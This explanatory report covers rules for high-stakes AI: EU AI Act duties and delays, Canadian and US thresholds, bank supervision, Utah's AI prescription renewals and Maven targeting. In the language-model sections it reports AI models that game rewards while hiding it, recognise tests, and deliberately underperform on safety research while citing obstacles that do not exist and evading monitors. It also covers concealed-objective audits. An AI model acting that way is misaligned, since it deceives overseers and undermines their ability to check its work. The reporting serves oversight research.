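Some institutions must also assess the effects on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, these are public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use a system to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Under Article 27, the institution must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. An ordinary company that uses a system to sort job applications does not have to do this. Amsterdam carried out similar assessments for its welfare check, but they did not settle welfare recipients' objection that the city should not score applicants at all.

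The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to an explanation of a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply to systems that run critical infrastructure.

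The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it. In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the EU's highest court found that data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. Article 86 therefore matters most when a person makes the decision after seeing a score, as the judge did in Eric Loomis's case. It does not cover Annex I systems, so a woman whose mammogram the software scored would have no claim under it.

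BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 requires only "clear and meaningful explanations". On a narrow reading, a bank could meet that standard by telling an applicant that it refused her mainly because of her credit score and that her debts were too high. She might still not know which debt the bank had counted. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) has written a manual for the Austrian government on how businesses should answer requests for explanations.

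### How a black box can comply

A black-box model can probably comply, even if nobody follows its calculation from beginning to end. For example, a bank might buy a credit model made of thousands of decision trees. In its instructions, the provider could give the share of borrowers who defaulted in each band of scores and warn that the model is less accurate for people with short credit histories. It could also add a tool that reruns the model with one fact changed. The bank would train its loan officers, let them approve people whom the model had scored too low, and keep checking the model's predictions against defaults. A loan officer could tell a refused applicant what part the score played in the decision and which facts lowered it most.

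aai-institute's engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* treats explainability techniques as one way to help meet Article 13. But the provider's instructions must also be correct. A provider might give hospitals false information if it presented a heat map as a reliable guide to what a network had detected without first testing it, for example by randomising the network's weights.

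The best argument against black boxes under the Act concerns decisions that the overseer cannot check in any other way. A radiologist can check a model's output against the mammogram, but a judge who receives a reoffending score calculated by a secret method has no way to check the prediction when making the decision. The judge also may not know whether the current charge has already raised the score. A court could conclude that this judge is unable to interpret the output, even if the provider reports high accuracy. No court has ruled on the point because the duty does not yet apply.

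For Annex III systems other than biometric ones, the provider checks its own compliance, usually with no outside review before the system goes into use. A company that sells credit scores will therefore decide for itself whether they are transparent enough, at least until an authority investigates.

### The 2026 delay

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July.

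Lawmakers said they agreed to the delay mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason. Banks were pleased, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Many civil society groups were unhappy, and more than 120 of them had signed an open letter in November 2025 opposing the wider package of changes to EU digital law as a historic rollback of people's rights.

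The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the right before then.

The treatment of older systems may matter more than the new dates. The high-risk duties will not apply to a system already on the market at the deadline unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without meeting those duties. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Such a rule is sensible because hospitals and banks cannot replace all their systems at once. But if retraining a model on new data counts as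 a significant change, the rule gives companies a reason not to retrain a model when its accuracy declines.

The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation did not remove the separate requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

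Institutions that use high-risk systems may now also process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This helps those who would rely on tested outcomes, because it makes comparisons between groups, like Amsterdam's, easier to carry out legally, though it doesn't require them.

### Unfinished standards and guidelines

If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the matching requirement in the Act. Much of what "interpret" and "oversee" mean in practice will therefore depend on the committees of technical experts who write these standards.

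According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026.

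By October 2026 only one of the standards had official recognition. That standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, and covers quality management, or how a provider organises and documents its work. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the standard on human oversight as still a draft, open for public comment until 7 October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standard on transparency as also under development. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the new dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the standards, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

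Outsiders have also complained that they cannot see how these committees work. One asked the Commission about transparency rules at the two standards bodies and the range of experts on the committee, then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission for more openness. The request matters here because deciding how much an overseer must understand is a decision about people's rights as well as a technical one.

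The Commission's guidance is also late. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, after various delays, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. These guidelines help a company decide whether its system is high-risk. The Commission must write separate guidelines on how to apply the requirements, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, and could use them to say whether a black box with good test results is transparent enough.

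### Green's case against relying on oversight

Clearer guidelines would not answer an objection from Ben Green. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made entirely by a machine. Others allow algorithms as long as an official remains free to disagree with them, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did with COMPAS. A third group, which included the draft AI Act, requires meaningful human involvement.

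Green argues that all three depend on people reliably judging an algorithm's advice, which the evidence suggests they cannot do. People follow wrong advice and reject right advice, and explanations do not fix this. People's overrides can also be unfair. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

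The second step in the argument is that ineffective oversight is worse than none. An agency can point to the official who checks the output to justify a faulty tool it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the seller can blame that official, who did not choose the tool and had no realistic chance of catching its mistake.

Suppose a system refuses 200 benefit claims, 40 of them wrongly, and officials review every refusal. They reverse 10 of the wrong refusals, but also 8 of the correct ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls only from 40 to 38. The agency can truthfully say that a person checked every refusal, even though 30 people are still denied benefits they were entitled to.

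Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its elected representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. If the agency could not show that its officials catch errors, it could not cite their presence as a reason to approve the tool.

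The benefits agency could run such a test by having experts decide a sample of claims without seeing the system's output, then comparing their answers with the final decisions, with and without review. Dane County's trial of a bail score and Sweden's trial of breast screening software both tested people and software together. But those trials took years, and an agency that had to run one for every tool would adopt few tools. That may be acceptable for a reoffending score, but it may harm sick people when the tool would get them their benefits sooner. The old procedure also needs to be tested the same way, since Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too.

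Green's criticism applies less strongly to the final AI Act than to a law that relies mainly on a human check, because oversight under Article 14 deals particularly with risks that remain after the provider has met other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and risk management. But a provider can still rely on an overseer to catch the remaining errors without testing whether that person catches them.

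### Accountability and the case for a reviewer

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had also questioned the value of a "human in the loop". They suggested that keeping overall accountability was more important.

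That makes sense for a bank whose software makes more decisions in an hour than its staff could review in a month. British banks already have to name the senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business, and a manager accountable for results has a reason to find out whether human review improves them. But accountability works only for errors that someone can see, and even an honest manager might never learn that the bank had refused a creditworthy woman.

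A loan applicant can tell a loan officer that a debt belongs to someone else. That information is unavailable to the model, and a human reviewer may be the only person who can hear it. Glenn Rodriguez had found the mistake in his parole questionnaire but lacked someone willing and able to correct it. Reviewing such a case differs from watching a stream of outputs for errors, because the reviewer looks at one case, with new evidence and a person who has a strong interest in pointing out what is wrong. Most of the experiments behind the first step of Green's argument did not test this kind of review.

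People can also do better than the tool, as Dane County's commissioners did, and they can refuse to continue when something is plainly wrong. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS followed written rules and was not a learned system. The agency later reviewed 62,784 of these accusations and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff.

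Both sides can use those figures. The gap does not prove that staff prevented errors, because they may have handled easier cases. Even if they did prevent some, they still let through thousands of false accusations. Human review seems worth having, but an institution would be unwise to treat it as proof that a system is safe.

Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, advises organisations to draw on EU data protection law, which gives people the right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. The affected person invokes that right by objecting. Organisations that follow this advice would spend more of their reviewers' time on contested cases and less on routine approval.

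### Canada's four levels and the American single threshold

Canada and the United States base their conditions for federal government use of machine learning on how much a decision can affect people, rather than on the AI Act's long list of uses.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to software that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. It covers hand-written rules as well as learned systems. A department first fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about matters such as whom the decision affects, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. The effects range from brief and reversible at level I to permanent at level IV.

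The conditions become stricter with each level. The system can make a decision without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Systems from level II upwards need review by outside or independent experts, and a level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. Departments must also give people a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached a decision.

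A system's impact score falls by 15% if the safeguards its department promises earn at least 80% of the available points. A system that scores 58% would be at level III, which runs from 51% to 75%, but the reduction brings it down to 49.3% and level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Good safeguards may justify the lower level, but the decision's effects on people are the same as before, and the department fills in the questionnaire itself.

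The American rules use a single threshold. A federal use is "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must then follow the White House budget office's minimum practices. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the category, but an agency can still argue that the output was not a principal basis because the official relied mainly on other information.

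An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The second ground is harder to defend than the first, because it depends on how the agency describes its operations, and the officer who decides works for that agency.

| | EU AI Act | Canada | United States |
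|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Public and private bodies | Federal departments | Federal agencies |
| Categories of impact | One, high-risk | Four levels | One, high-impact |
| Human role | A competent overseer who can override | A person decides at levels III and IV | Trained operators and suitable oversight |
| Who classifies the system | Usually the provider | The department | The agency |
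| Status | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | In force since 2019, with revisions in 2023 and June 2025 | Agencies had to comply by 3 April 2026 |

An advantage of Canada's scale is that small decisions carry small duties, so a department has less reason to deny that its system is covered. With a single threshold, every duty begins at the same line, so an agency has more to gain from relabelling a use that falls just above it. Canada's rule is also clearer about who decides. But it relies most on a human decision-maker where the stakes are highest, and Green objects that this person may simply approve what the system suggests.

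The American requirement for testing before deployment could help with that, because the tests are supposed to reflect the results an agency expects in real use. An agency could meet the requirement by testing its officials and software together on cases with known answers. But it could also meet it by testing the software alone and assuming that the officials will catch the software's errors.

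## General-purpose language models in banks, medicine and military targeting

A general-purpose language model can do many jobs, whereas each learned system in the earlier cases had one, such as warning of sepsis or scoring loan applicants. It is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then to follow instructions. A bank can use the same model to summarise loan files, answer customers and write software. If the bank also lets the model send money through its payment system, the model becomes part of an agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text.

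### Why the earlier conditions fit badly

An institution can specify one permitted use for a language model, but good results on that use are a poor guide to results on another. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' productivity and the quality of their work on many tasks. But on one complex management problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. A firm that had tested the AI only on the other tasks would not have discovered this.

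Suppliers also replace language models often. The Swedish breast screening trial took years to test one version of one product, and a language model might go through several versions in that time. A new version can be worse in ways the supplier's tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

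Some models can also tell a test from real use, so they might behave differently in a study, which was not a concern with the pneumonia network. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, distinguished transcripts of tests from those of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Other researchers have prompted or trained models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities.

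Mistakes do more harm when agents make them. If a credit model overestimates a risk, a loan officer can still approve the loan, but if an agent pays the wrong account, the money is gone before anyone checks. Mistakes also accumulate when agents pass work to one another. If five agents handle a case in turn, and each is right 95% of the time and never corrects an earlier mistake, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

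### Whether the written reasoning mentions what swayed the model

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also output from the network, and it may leave out whatever decided the answer, even though a loan officer who reads it could feel that the model is interpretable.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model answered C without the hint and A with it, the hint had probably changed the answer. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the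 time.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on questions where it earned a reward for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this more than 99% of the time. In five of the experiment's six versions, its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, the reasoning often contained a long, plausible argument for the wrong answer.

A model's explanation can differ from its computation even when nothing is at stake. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

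Other results are more encouraging. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint test with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing to use them. The reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that monitors with access to a model's reasoning caught much more misbehaviour than monitors with access only to its actions and answers. Checking written reasoning is therefore a good way to look for problems, especially on hard tasks, but the absence of a factor from the reasoning is only weak evidence that it played no part.

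Newer models still give false reasons for what they do. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and cited obstacles that did not exist. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research on making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. The company found the gap by comparing results on the two sets of tasks, which did not require trusting the model's account of its work.

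A lender could test a language model's loan refusals by changing one fact in the application and running the model again. It would have to repeat this many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The lender would learn more this way than by asking the model to explain its refusals. If it relied on those explanations, its letters to applicants might name the wrong factors.

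### The gap in the American banking guidance

When US bank regulators replaced their guidance on models in April 2026, they left out general-purpose language models. The OCC, which supervises national banks, explained that generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also still covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates. A language model that reads a loan application and writes "decline" produces no estimate that a reviewer could compare with the number of defaults.

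*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old rules suited language models badly but objects that regulators put nothing in their place. Under the old approach, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. If several AI agents work on one case, a bank may have trouble saying who is responsible for the result. The bank may also have to pay for any damage itself because, according to the article, suppliers often cap their liability by contract at 12 months of fees, and since January insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

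The exclusion did not exempt banks from the law. An examiner could still ask how a bank tested its agents, but the examiner and the bank had no common text to work from.

### The examiners' framework

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for its examiners. In the title, "Super Intelligence" means AI, although the term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. President Trump signed an order in September making it the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

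In a footnote, the OCC defines "super intelligence" (SI) as everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, plus the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of that technology. This definition includes plain credit models, although in another footnote the OCC leaves those to the April guidance. The OCC says it prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI" and that a human reviewed and approved it.

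The framework grades a use by how much damage a failure could do and how much the system can do without a person, and gives less weight to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows written rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Grading each use separately deals with the problem that a language model has no single intended use, since the same model can need light controls in one department and strict ones in another.

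*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank might record about each use of an agent: what the agent is and is not for, which data it can reach, what it can do, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank would reassess the use after a material change. To grade the risk, it might consider whether anyone can reverse the decision, how many customers it affects, how sensitive the data are and how well people can explain the output. Explainability is one of several factors, so a bank could accept an opaque system if it limited what the system could do.

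A human reviewer can be "in the loop", approving each output before the bank acts on it, or "on the loop", watching the system and able to step in. The choice may depend on volume. If an agent handles 6,000 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all takes 200 hours, a full eight-hour day for 25 people. A bank that will not hire that many reviewers has to rely on someone on the loop, who will see most mistakes only after the money has moved. It could also put people in the loop for large payments only.

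The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Much of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Still, banks can use it to see what examiners are likely to ask, which gives them a reason to prepare answers. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly, which suits a fast-changing technology but makes the framework less reliable for a bank planning a two-year project.

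### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah chose to suspend some of its rules for a trial. In January 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers questions and pays $4.

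The system may only renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change one or handle controlled drugs. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the trial also excludes drugs that need regular laboratory tests. The system must pass the case to a doctor if a patient reports a worrying symptom or if it detects a possible drug interaction.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

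| Phase | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Every renewal, soon after it has gone |
| 3 | A random sample |

Accounts differ on when the trial moves from one phase to the next. Healthesystems describes phase 1 as the first 250 patients and phase 2 as the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) report that the 250-patient count applies to each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 medicines would average fewer than two per medicine.

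If doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250 cases in a class, the true rate for that class could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, by the same arithmetic that gave the test hours for aircraft software. After another 1,000 cases without a dangerous renewal, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%. Dinsmore puts the phase 3 sample at about 10%, so if one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, doctors would find about one dangerous case for every 10,000 renewals.

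### Objections, liability and results

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on licensing doctors, complained in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members that it had learned of the agreement late, and asked the state to suspend the trial. Officials refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. This addressed the board's concern about phase 1, but not its concern about what would follow.

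The system may also lack information that a patient's own doctor has, such as a record of a kidney problem that the patient forgets to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require access to such records, and compared the information available in the trial with what American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. An interpretable model would not help here, because a doctor who followed every step of its calculation would still not learn about the kidney problem.

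The trial also depends on federal regulators not intervening. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah's officials waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The federal exemption for software whose advice a clinician can independently review may not cover phase 3, when clinicians do not see most renewals.

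Liability is less clear than the stages of review. In phase 1 a licensed doctor authorises each renewal, so an injured patient has an obvious person to sue, but in phase 3 there will usually be no such doctor. Doctronic said at the launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the system. This makes an injured patient more likely to receive some money, but a court would still have to decide what counts as negligence by software and whether the company was at fault.

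After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where the system and the doctors had disagreed as between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

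From January to September, the system received 2,317 requests and left more than 74% of them uncompleted, according to data that Nonalgorithmic credits to the public radio station KUER. Axios's reporter, for instance, asked for a renewal that is normally eligible and got a video call with a doctor instead. Frequent referrals may be a sign of caution, but they also reduce the time the system saves doctors.

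Doctronic has reported that its system agreed with doctors 97% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret. If doctors approve 97% of routine renewals, a program that approved every renewal would score the same. It would be more useful to know how often the system refused renewals that doctors would also refuse. Doctors who see the system's answer before giving their own may also agree with it too easily, as clinicians did with the biased model in Jabbour's experiment. The state could check for this by having some doctors decide before they see the system's answer.

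Utah has expanded its experiment without waiting for firmer evidence. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, describes further trials with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

People near a military target have no protection comparable to a Utah patient's option to ask for a doctor, and whoever reviews the target may have little time. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. The company Palantir now supplies a version that combines images, sensor data and intelligence reports and helps staff choose targets.

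The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is at most

24 × 60 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds per target.

This is the average interval between targets, which may be much shorter than the time staff spent on each one, because many people work at once and may have prepared some targets before the war. Spending half an hour of one person's time on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day. The pace alone therefore cannot show that nobody checked the targets properly, but records of who reviewed each one and for how long could.

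One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside it can say how much each reported cause contributed or whether Maven proposed the target.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Next Web (June 2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A supplier that does not know how a customer used its model cannot check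 whether the model worked or fix whatever went wrong.

The possible causes call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, staff most needed to know when someone had last confirmed what the building was. Even a perfect explanation of the model's calculation would have pointed them to the same outdated record. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, the problem was who had the authority to stop a strike. If staff relied too heavily on the software, the experiments on automation bias suggest that showing them its reasons might not have helped.

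Pentagon policy does not specify how much checking is enough. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and controls that trained operators could readily understand. But the directive applies to weapons, and software that recommends a target to a person may not count as one. The directive also does not define "appropriate" as a number of minutes or a list of checks. An officer who approves a target after a brief glance has technically made the final decision, and Ben Green objects to this kind of oversight in government offices.

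### Interpretability as a gate for the most capable models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued that opacity should worry anyone who wanted to use such models. He wrote that it was already keeping AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, because developers could not set firm limits on how a model might fail. He called for something like an MRI scan for AI, which would let developers find a model's faults by examining its internal workings. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

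Amodei favoured light rules that would make companies disclose how they test their models, including with interpretability methods, rather than a ban on every model that nobody fully understood. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* goes a little further. It proposes that federal agencies buying AI for high-stakes work prefer more interpretable systems and count a lack of understanding against a system. The memo concedes that nobody can yet rank systems by interpretability.

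Nobody can read a network with billions of weights the way they can read the pneumonia model's curves, so researchers look for patterns of activity inside it that correspond to recognisable ideas. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity corresponding to "Texas", which led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the model's own account of its reasoning, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the answer change. They reported that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

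Such methods can help find hidden faults. In an Anthropic exercise from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, did not. The result supports giving auditors that access, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability and how much from searching the training data.

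Researchers still have trouble using what they find inside models to improve the models' behaviour. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2026 study of a medical task in which the share of hazards detectable from a model's internal activity was 53 percentage points higher than the share reflected in its answers. Methods that intervened on that activity could not reliably correct the answers. In another comparison, ordinary instructions and further training steered models better than a leading interpretability method did.

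Hospitals and banks also face a practical obstacle. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out that most of these methods need direct access to a model's weights, which the owners of the most capable models usually keep secret. A bank that rents such a model would have to rely on the supplier's inspection, and a loan officer would be even less able to interpret it. At present, then, interpretability could be required of developers, but hardly of operators.

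Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability is reliable enough to decide whether a model may be used. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that current tools miss too much. Researchers may miss a deceptive goal inside a model because they looked for the wrong pattern or because the goal is spread across many patterns. He would keep interpretability as one of several layers of defence, and thinks that testing behaviour is not reliable enough alone either.

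His argument does little to weaken the case for interpretability research. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in the test may be misleading, and examining its internals is one of the few ways to check. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that developers cannot fully establish a model's objectives without interpretability. It is harder to say whether anyone should delay a useful system until the method works. A delay does little harm if the old procedure is good, but a great deal if patients are going without their medicines.

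### Reporting what an institution can check

Konrad and colleagues use the term "open-box fallacy" for the demand that researchers explain a model's internal workings before anyone may use it. They argue that permission should instead cover one use by one institution, and should depend on whether people can check, monitor, contest and stop that use. They still value evidence about a model's internal workings, and would give it particular weight in the search for deceptive goals.

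They propose that developers and regulators publish six facts about each use, which they call its verification coverage. Utah's trial shows what the answers might look like:

| Component | What to report | Utah's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Share of real use that falls within the approved purpose | Renewals from a fixed list of medicines |
| Verifier strength | Whether someone can check each output | Doctors check all renewals, later a sample |
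| Monitoring maturity | A statistically sound plan for finding failures after release | Monthly reports to the state |
| Accountability clarity | A named responsible party | Doctronic, under its agreement with the state |
| Contestability | A way to get reasons and appeal | Patients can ask for a doctor |
| Revocation readiness | Set limits, and a named person who acts when the system crosses them | The state can cancel the agreement |

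Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A use with five of the six components would average 0.83, but under this rule it scores 0 and may not go ahead. The rule stops a company from making up for a missing appeal route with excellent accuracy. A score of 1 only allows the institution to consider the use, which it can still reject as too risky.

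Konrad and colleagues rate five existing fields as high, medium or low on each of the six components. Medicine is low on monitoring because only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration had documents containing a prospective study of performance after sale. Credit is also low on monitoring, employment on revocation, and self-driving vehicles on appeals. Criminal justice is low on four components. If "low" counts as zero, all five fields fail the rule, and medicine gets the same score as criminal justice. The six separate ratings are more informative, and Konrad and colleagues insist that nobody publish the score without them.

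Most of the proposed evidence also concerns whether something is documented. For example, a hospital could document a monitoring plan that never detects a failure. Konrad and colleagues propose that independent evaluators assess each use and publish their disagreements. That would help if the evaluators tested whether the plan worked.

For decisions that have no good check, Konrad and colleagues would forbid a system to act alone but still let it advise a named, accountable person. Targeting software formally meets this condition, since an officer approves each strike. The people a strike would hit cannot contest it beforehand, so the officer's review must also serve as an appeal. The Pentagon has not published evidence of how often such reviews catch mistakes.
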